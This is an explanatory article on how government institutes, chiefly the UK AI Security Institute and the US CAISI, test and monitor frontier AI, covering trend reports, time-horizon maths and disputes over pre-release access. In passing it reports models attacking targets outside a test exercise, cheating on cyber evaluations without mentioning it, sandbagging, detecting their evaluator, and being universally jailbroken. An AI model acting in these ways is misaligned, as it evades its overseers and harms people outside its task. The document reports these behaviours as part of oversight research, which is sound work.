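# How governments and international bodies monitor frontier AI

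## What is government monitoring of frontier AI, and which bodies do it?

Government monitoring of frontier AI is how states and international organisations track what the most capable AI models can do, how companies build and release them, and what harm follows. Most of the bodies that do this are new. Britain set up a national institute for testing advanced models in November 2023, the United States announced one the same month, and the European Union opened an AI Office in 2024. Some of these bodies test models themselves, while others rely on documents that companies must file by law or summarise publicly available research.

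*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) defines monitoring as repeating measurements over time, so that officials notice changes and can use them in policy. A single test of a model is one such measurement. A monitoring body collects information about a model or a developer, assesses what it means, reports the result, and gets that result to somebody who can act on it, whether a minister, a regulator or the developer.

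The last two steps can happen separately. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026), the British testing body known as AISI, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. That letter both reported the findings and delivered them, in public. AISI's American counterpart had by then stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), while PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a request that its officials report informally to a White House office. Findings may well reach a decision-maker this way, perhaps faster than through publication, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

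Monitoring is narrower than regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the regulation of advanced models into three building blocks: setting safety standards, giving regulators visibility into development through registration and reporting, and making companies comply. Monitoring provides the visibility. A body can monitor without setting or enforcing standards, and AISI is the clearest example. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), states that it is not a regulator, will not declare any system "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions. The EU AI Office, by contrast, monitors companies to enforce a law against them.

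Private groups also track AI, through projects such as Stanford University's AI Index, which Clark helped to write. Whittlestone and Clark wrote that these groups lack a government's access to national data, and that a think tank's project may not last as long as a function established by a public mandate. According to the British founding document, tests touching on national security also require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

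### Models, compute and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is far from being one now. Anderljung and colleagues limit the term to broad models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The "could" matters because a government that waited for proof of danger would start monitoring only after the model existed. Their definition excludes narrow systems, such as a drug-discovery program that proposed more than 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers used it to look for poisons. AISI's founding remit also covers narrow systems with a high potential for harm.

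Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so laws often start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 of 2024, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". Training compute is useful to officials because a developer knows both counts before training starts. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that better data and algorithms can produce the same capability with less compute, so they proposed it only as a first filter.

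An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might ask a model to break into a simulated computer network and record how far it gets. Under the British definition, an evaluation also does not pass or fail a model or set conditions for its release.

Such tests are called pre-deployment testing when an outside body runs them before a model's release. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the US standards agency NIST, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. CAISI is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models and is part of NIST. Developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which let testers learn whether a model could help with a weapon even if the public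 version would refuse.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or test the models. The AI Security Institute tested two recent Chinese examples, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyberattacks and found them about as capable as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments can examine open-weight models more easily than any other kind, but they have the least power to act on what they find because developers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

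### Three ways to learn about a model

A government can learn about a model because the developer agrees to show it, because the law requires the developer to, or because the facts are public.

AISI and CAISI depend mainly on companies' consent. A company can bring their testers in early and show them far more than a customer sees, but it can refuse. A government can also interrupt access. In the autumn of 2026, AISI lost early access for 17 days after the White House asked developers to hold new models back (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee states in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's.

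A legal duty removes the company's option to refuse. The EU's AI Act imposes such duties, and China requires developers to file information before they launch many public chatbots. Britain may follow. In October 2026 its government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the clause as covering firms anywhere in the world. It is unclear whether a duty that broad would work. The Commons committee notes that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

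Governments can use public information without anyone's permission. It includes research papers, products that an official can buy like any other customer, and open weights. CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which NIST lists among its work, shows that governments can learn a lot this way, even about models from a rival country. But this information becomes available only when a model is released, and a model that a company uses only internally leaves almost no public trace unless an employee talks.

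### From the 2021 proposal to Bletchley

In August 2021, Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments should monitor AI mainly through public information. They made an exception for security, where they expected some monitoring to use classified data and perhaps confidential exchanges with industry about emerging threats. Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Clark at Anthropic, which has since become one of the companies governments watch most closely.

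The two argued that facial recognition and deepfakes had spread before governments understood them. Ministers who wanted to catch up convened panels of experts, which the two considered too slow and too occasional. They argued that governments could instead track AI continuously, as they do inflation, because the field already produced the necessary data in benchmark scores, open papers and estimates of computing power.

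Whittlestone and Clark used bias in facial recognition as their worked example. In 2018 the Gender Shades project showed that commercial systems performed unevenly across gender and skin type. The next year NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found large disparities between groups. Both audits tested products at one moment, but vendors keep updating them, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted the same tests run continuously. They also hoped monitoring would give governments early warning of powerful systems. Language models become more capable as the compute behind them increases, so a government that tracked where large amounts of compute were going could guess who would build the next powerful system.

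The two thought the state should do much of this work itself and contract out only parts, because government staff would know what policymakers needed and could apply their skills to later problems. They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would release harmful products unhindered, lawmakers would be caught unprepared and write hurried laws, and industry would fund measurement schemes that suited its own interests.

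The paper warns that its own proposal could lead a government to build a "measurement body" with poor connections to the parts of government that make decisions. It is still right to ask whether each institution founded since has this problem. A footnote says that governments should seek no more information from companies than an ordinary customer could get. That limit made the plan inexpensive and hard to object to, but it also ruled out examining models before they go on sale, which later became the central activity of the testing institutes.

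That limit ended in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The British government secured pledges of early access to models from three leading laboratories. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, welcomed the pledges, arguing that a government must know where and how AI is being developed before overseeing it. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* set out a more detailed arrangement, in which companies would voluntarily report evaluation results and compute requirements to a government office, before and during deployment, for models above a certain level of compute or capability. In July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* examined how the British government and individual regulators could monitor AI, and where existing monitoring fell short.

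At the summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government made its Frontier AI Taskforce, a team it had announced in April with £100 million, into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, which is close to what Whittlestone and Clark had wanted. But the reasoning about information had changed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed that most evaluations of the leading models were taking place inside the companies and that outsiders could not verify the results, so the institute would depend on access to the models themselves. The countries at the summit also agreed to a shared review of the science under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now the International AI Safety Report.

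AISI took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* while at OpenAI.

Some now want monitoring to go well beyond what companies consent to. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should at minimum require companies to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and should protect employees who speak out. Five years ago, the case for monitoring focused on what customers could see, but these measures would reveal information that only the company has. Without them, the paper warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

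### The main bodies

The table lists the main bodies. For a publication or network with no agency responsible for it, the table lists the arrangement that produces it.

| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Main source of information | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI), UK | November 2023 | Government decision; no statutory power to demand access | Developers' consent; public models | Evaluations; Frontier AI Trends Report |
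| CAISI, US | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | Direction of the commerce secretary; voluntary agreements | Developers' consent; public models | Evaluations; testing guidance |
| AI Office, EU | 2024 | Commission decision; powers under the EU AI Act | Legal duties on providers | Supervision; guidance for providers |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 2014; generative AI rules since August 2023 | Chinese regulations | Compulsory filings | Approvals; public lists of registered services |
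| Shanghai AI Laboratory, China | 2020 | State-backed research institute; no regulatory power | Public models; its own research | Risk frameworks and assessments |
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | Agreement at the Bletchley summit | Published research | Full editions and shorter Key Updates |
| OECD AI Policy Observatory | 2020 | Mandate from member states | National policy data; news reports; experts | Policy database; incident monitor |
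| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 2025 | General Assembly resolution | Published research | Annual summary report |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | 2024, under an earlier name | Agreement among governments | Members' joint tests | Shared testing practices |

The American centre has changed its name twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order of 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and by November the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Official documents such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) now use the initials CAISSI, but most of the centre's published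 work still carries the name CAISI.

### Mandate, access and timeliness

These bodies differ so much that comparing them requires common measures, and two useful ones are mandate and access to information. A body's mandate covers what it has to do, what it may demand and whom it answers to. Its access to information covers which of the three routes it can use, how early in a model's life it can use them, and whether it sees the model with or without safeguards. A strong mandate does not guarantee good access, and AISI has had remarkable access with a weak mandate.

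Timeliness takes more care, because "late" can mean several things. It depends on four dates: when something happened, when the monitoring body knew, when it reported, and when someone acted. Suppose that on 1 March a company releases a closed model that is unusually good at breaking into networks. A testing institute without early access establishes this on 20 April and reports it on 1 June, and a minister orders new protections for hospitals on 1 September. The institute takes seven weeks to find out and six more to report, and the government takes three months to respond. Faster publication would shorten only the six weeks between finding out and reporting.

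Whether six months is too long depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. AISI's cyber figures suggest that an open-weight model of similar skill could be available to anyone between July and October, so the hospitals might or might not have their protections in time. If open-weight models still lagged as far behind as they did in 2025, the hospitals would have had their protections by the time the first such model appeared.

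Pre-deployment testing is valuable mainly because it can put the second date before the release, but it does not catch everything. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that some risks surface only once companies and agencies are using a system, and that evaluation tends to lag behind deployment. The first date can also be hard to establish. If a company has used a model internally for months, the event that matters may have happened long before the release, and outsiders may never learn when. The last date is often just as hard to establish, since governments seldom record which report, if any, prompted them to act.

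## What do the trend reports of national AI institutes measure?

A trend report combines evaluations of many models over time to show how quickly capabilities are changing. The main British example is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. Before that report, AISI had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

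The UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report measures what models can do in controlled tests. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the report is not a forecast and does not assess the risks AI poses in the real world. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists public understanding, policy decisions and work with developers among the report's uses.

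### How AISI combined two years of tests

The report covers language models that companies released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI tested the models' skill at cyberattacks, knowledge of chemistry and biology, and ability to carry out long software tasks alone. It also tested capabilities that could help a model evade human control, the strength of companies' safeguards, and effects on society such as political persuasion.

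The simplest tests are question sets and "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. Software marks both. Longer tasks require a model to write a full laboratory procedure or move through a simulated computer network. For some questions, AISI instead had experts attack the safeguards or volunteers take part in randomised trials.

AISI usually ran each model ten times on each task, calculated the share of successes, and averaged those shares across tasks. It based its error bars on the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task success rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If the rates on 25 tasks had a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be 0.4 / 5, or eight percentage points, and a gap of a few points between two models would mean little. These error bars measure how much a score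 depends on the choice of tasks, but not whether the tasks resemble real attacks.

Most of the charts then show a "best so far" line, which rises when a model beats all earlier ones and never falls. This is a reasonable way to follow the frontier, but it hides models that did worse than their predecessors. AISI also dated each model by its first release, although it had tested updated versions of some models from before 2025. This credits those models with improvements made after their release, so progress may have been faster than the charts suggest.

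AISI does not name any model or company in the report's own results, because it wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. Readers learn that one company's safeguards failed within ten minutes, but not which company's. AISI also withheld the details of high-risk tasks, and some of its methods for them, to prevent misuse. It received some of the models before release or with different safeguards from the public version, and the charts do not separate these from the rest.

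### What the first edition found

The table gives the main results with the human performance or other comparison behind each.

| Test | Earlier result | Latest result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 | Tasks suited to a person early in a cybersecurity career |
| Software tasks at least an hour long | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 | Experts' estimates of how long a person would need |
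| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 | No human baseline |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts, 2022 | 60% above experts, 2025 | Experts scored 38% |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | First model above experts, mid-2024 | Almost 90% above experts, 2025 | Experts scored 44% |
| Expert time to defeat biological safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | Two models released six months apart |

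AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need, from a technically minded non-expert to a veteran with at least ten years in the field. In 2025 it tested the first model that could complete a task at the top level. The 50% result on apprentice tasks is harder to interpret, because the report's summary defines an apprentice as someone with less than a year of experience and its glossary as someone with one to three years. Models were much weaker at sustained attacks. In one simulated network with nine flags, they found the easiest of the first three flags increasingly often but seldom found the other two.

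The biology results are less superhuman than they sound, because experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored only 38% on the questions. A model that did 60% better scored about 61%. AISI therefore also tested whether models gave useful help. It had models write laboratory procedures, which another language model graded from 1 to 10. A score below 5 meant that an essential component was missing. Laboratory work confirmed that selected procedures were feasible. Models first produced feasible procedures in late 2024.

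AISI then gave frontier models to people without a scientific background and asked them to write a procedure for recovering a virus. Their odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times those of a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio of success rates is smaller. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 1 to 4, and multiplying those by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 54% for the group with AI. This result is stronger evidence about misuse than the question scores because it measures what people achieved with the model. But writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out, and AISI gave no success rate for laboratory work, reporting only that novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks.

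The self-replication tasks test steps a model would need to take to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks or renting a cloud provider's computers. The best models were good at getting money and computing power but struggled to install copies on new machines and keep them running. AISI used simplified versions of 11 of the 20 tasks in its test set. It found no model that tried to replicate without instructions.

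AISI's experts measured safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that makes a model comply with a wide range of requests it should refuse. They found one for every system they tested. This took ten minutes and a publicly known weakness for one model, and more than seven hours and a new technique for another released six months later. The UK government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, but the comparison covers only two unnamed models and one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse. AISI found that basic, widely available attacks still worked on some other recent systems. Across models, general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The 40-fold figure shows what a developer can achieve by working on safeguards, which many developers had not done.

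To measure persuasion, AISI compared how much people's political attitudes changed after they talked to a model with the change in a control group. Larger models changed attitudes more, and training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a separate experiment, people who researched political issues with AI ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet.

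### How to estimate a doubling time

The report also estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. Length here means the time a human expert would need, however long the model takes. AISI borrowed the method from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

An evaluator first assigns every task a human completion time and measures how often each model succeeds at it. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and the evaluator fits a curve to that decline. In a simplified form, the probability that a model completes a task of length *t* is

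p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and *b* is how steeply its success falls off. The length *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The evaluator then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve. With only two models, the doubling time is the number of months between them divided by log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon).

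In an invented example, the horizon rises from 10 minutes to 60 in 12 months. This sixfold increase is log₂(6), or about 2.58 doublings, so the doubling time is 12 / 2.58, or about 4.6 months.

The doubling time depends on which tasks are in the test set. Suppose the long tasks suited AI unusually well, and a fairer selection would have put the later horizon at 40 minutes. Growth would then be fourfold, and the doubling time six months. An error that affected all the human times equally would not change the doubling time, because if every task took people half as long as the evaluator believed, both horizons would halve and their ratio would stay the same. Errors confined to the long tasks would change it, and human times are hardest to collect for those tasks.

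Raising the success threshold from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon but does not necessarily change the doubling time. Solving the formula for 80% success gives a horizon of h × 4^(−1/b), which for b = 1 is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The invented horizons of 10 and 60 minutes become 2.5 and 15, still a sixfold rise, so the doubling time stays the same. It changes only if newer models differ from older ones in how sharply their reliability declines as tasks get longer. If b were 0.8 for the later model, its 80% horizon would be about 10.6 minutes, and the doubling time would lengthen to about 5.8 months.

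The last few models can affect the estimated doubling time the most. If a third invented model, released three months after the second, had a horizon of 240 minutes, the best-fitting line through all three points would give a doubling time of about 3.6 months instead of 4.6. Nobody could tell at that point whether the new model was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. AISI faced this uncertainty in the spring of 2026.

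### The cyber trend speeds up

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the cyber time horizon, now measured at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold when it doubles every eight months.

The change of threshold does not explain the difference, since AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%. The change of period might explain part of it. The chart in the trends report begins in early 2023, while the new estimate begins with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. If progress was slower in the first two years, leaving them out shortens the doubling time even if the pace has not changed since. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left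 out any one model, and METR's data on software tasks gave 4.2 months for about the same period.

AISI had reached the 4.7-month figure internally in February, so for about three months the latest public estimate was one the institute had already replaced.

By May, the 4.7-month estimate also looked too slow. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both far exceeded the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were part of a faster one. AISI was also running out of tasks that were hard enough. Only six would take a human eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its limit on the tokens a model could read and write.

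This limit, 2.5 million tokens per task, keeps old and new models comparable, but it also affects the trend. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) found that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon at the frontier from roughly two hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9, although AISI fitted the two trends to different sets of models. Unless AISI had added longer tasks since May, the 14-hour figure is beyond the longest task in the set and comes from extending the fitted curve.

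AISI concluded that evaluators should report how a model's score rises with the computing power it is allowed to use, instead of one score at a fixed limit. Officials would learn more from this, because an attacker with money faces no such limit. It would also make progress harder to summarize in headlines like "doubling every eight months".

### Tests of single models

Since spring 2026, AISI has published much of its evidence separately for each named model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* appeared in April, the same month Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

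Mythos Preview also became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts. A test result can therefore go out of date when a company updates a model, even if it releases no new product. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

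Some of the tests examine behaviour instead of ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's model before its public release. AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Another language model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. A time horizon cannot measure this behaviour, because a model can become more capable without becoming more or less inclined to break rules.

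AISI does not seem to have published a second trends report, although both it and the government had promised regular editions. Its blog listed none up to late October 2026, and in December its research pages still directed readers to the first. AISI keeps the cyber trend up to date on its blog, but lists no similar update there for the 2025 scores in biology or self-replication, which are probably well out of date.

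AISI has instead published trends on narrower subjects. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) uses the institute's pre-release tests to track how easily overseers can catch a model doing something undesirable. Many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

AISI agreed in May 2026 to exchange research findings with Australia's institute, and the international network of institutes met in Seoul in July to discuss good practice in evaluation. The American centre, CAISI, also publishes trend lines, including one in a joint test with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

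### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. For each open-weight model, the institute looked for a closed model with about the same scores and counted the months between their releases. The scores came from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and from the institute's simulated networks.

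On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. In "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which gives the seven-month gap. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore trailed the frontier by more than seven months in sustained attacks.

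AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them. Its figure for the gap, six to ten months, comes from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and was its first published analysis of the gap. The trends report had also given a gap of four to eight months, but that figure came from other organisations' data on general ability, so the two figures are not part of the same series.

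Cost matters as well as time. A full-length run in a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The open-weight models' safeguards also barely hindered AISI, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

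The joint test of Kimi K3 followed within weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of "The Last Ones", well below the 28.5 of the best American models but slightly more than the 16 that AISI had reported for Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 came out in July, five months after Opus 4.6, so by this measure the gap stayed within AISI's range. The model also finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, little more than three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. The time defenders have to prepare therefore depends on whether they are worried about attacks that work once in ten attempts or only about attacks that work reliably.

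The average number of steps also hides differences in the kind of outcome models reach. On a public set of 41 tasks built from real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on an average of 20 tasks. CAISI's trend line combines results like these into one scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance after that gain. Kimi K3's position on the scale is uncertain because it is based only on this set of tasks.

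### Can the tests keep up?

A test that the best models always pass shows only that they have at least the ability it requires. In April 2026, AISI wrote that simulated networks without defences would soon no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another, and it promised harder ones with active monitoring and incident response.

The next network AISI described publicly was Zero Energy, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its builders reviewed the design for security and deliberately left no route in, so a model had to find an unintended weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected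 the test to hold "for a lot longer".

The result has limits because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the simulation still had no security team watching, as Thesis9 notes. Even so, the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, so this test cannot measure any improvement in the next model. Scores relative to experts also have a ceiling. Where experts score 44%, a perfect score is only 127% better than theirs, and by 2025 the best models were already almost 90% better.

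Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently. If a model hides an ability, which is called sandbagging, its scores will be too low. AISI had shown that models could sandbag when instructed to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for unprompted sandbagging. It found no model that stated in its reasoning an intention to underperform, though in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently.

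That was fair evidence in 2025, but it is weaker now. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined models that broke the rules of the institute's cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the test software. Every model examined tried this at least some of the time, often without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Models could presumably underperform without mentioning it too. Disguising a test is also difficult. AISI disclosed that in April 2026 an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments worked out which organisation was running it, despite countermeasures.

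Cheating makes scores too high. AISI says that its staff read test records by hand before it publishes a capability result, and that to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated one. The second claim is hard to verify because reviewers can't know what they missed. Reviewing also takes time, and AISI warned that pressure for speed could make thorough checks difficult.

Outsiders cannot rerun most of the tests because AISI keeps many tasks private. It has good reasons to, since published tasks could help attackers and could end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. AISI has published its framework for building cyber tests, the paper behind its self-replication tasks, and its persuasion study, which appeared in *Science*. The test of Kimi K3 used a public set of tasks, so others can repeat that part.

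METR's similar doubling time is the best outside support for the cyber trend, though it supports the trend's speed more than its level. It is also not fully independent, since both groups use the same method and many of the same models. If human completion time is a poor measure of difficulty for AI, both estimates are less reliable.

Even accurate scores do not show how much damage a model could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* examines the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its release. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of harm, but a weaker reason to doubt the score itself. In the joint test with CAISI, evaluators switched off safeguards that ordinary users of the American models face, and the simulated networks had no defenders. AISI acknowledged that it could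 not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

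## What happens when access to new models depends on the developers' consent?

AISI has no statutory power to demand unreleased models, so it can test them only if their developers agree. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model without giving it to AISI, and reports followed that the White House wanted American agencies to test new models first. Early access resumed in October, but a committee of MPs has since listed this lack of legal power among the gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

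### What the developers agree to

Several leading companies agreed at the Bletchley summit to let governments test their models before release. The British government later signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set out each side's intentions but are not legally binding. Cooperation was uneven at first. In 2024 MPs on the Commons science committee raised concerns about press reports that AISI could not get some developers' models before release, according to Computer Weekly.

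In its first year, the AI Security Institute (AISI) focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces an October 2025 answer in which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that AISI tests models both before and after release. AISI's total of more than 30 tested models therefore does not show how often developers gave it early access.

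The government rarely discloses how long AISI has a model before launch. On 9 September 2026 the Cabinet Office said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "only last week", before its public release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Taken literally, the statement means that AISI did at least some of its testing in the last few days before launch, though it may have started earlier. A developer can sometimes fix a particular weakness in a few days, but hospitals or banks would have almost no time to prepare.

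Developers also supply versions that customers cannot get. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which AISI used Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5, so AISI needs a developer's help even after a launch. AISI could also study the model's written reasoning, which developers often hide from customers or show only in summary.

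It is less clear what AISI may publish. The trade association techUK (2024) noted that the institute would not disclose detailed results or methods, to prevent manipulation of the tests. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta models before release, as it had Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models AISI can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow. Developers' commercial interests therefore affect what the public learns, including whether AISI tested a model at all.

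### The autumn of 2026

Until September, Anthropic had cooperated closely with AISI. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two leading models, before their release. But in June the US government also showed that it could override such arrangements by imposing temporary export restrictions that in effect barred foreign users from both models.

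According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The company had designed the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, two of the fields that AISI tests most closely. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

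In its announcement, Anthropic said only that the model was available to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access quickly (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). This explains why British customers did not have the model, but not why the UK AI Security Institute, which had seen its predecessor, did not have it either.

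On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the report in the Commons. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it might also help keep people safer. The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models from then on.

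Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI followed on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

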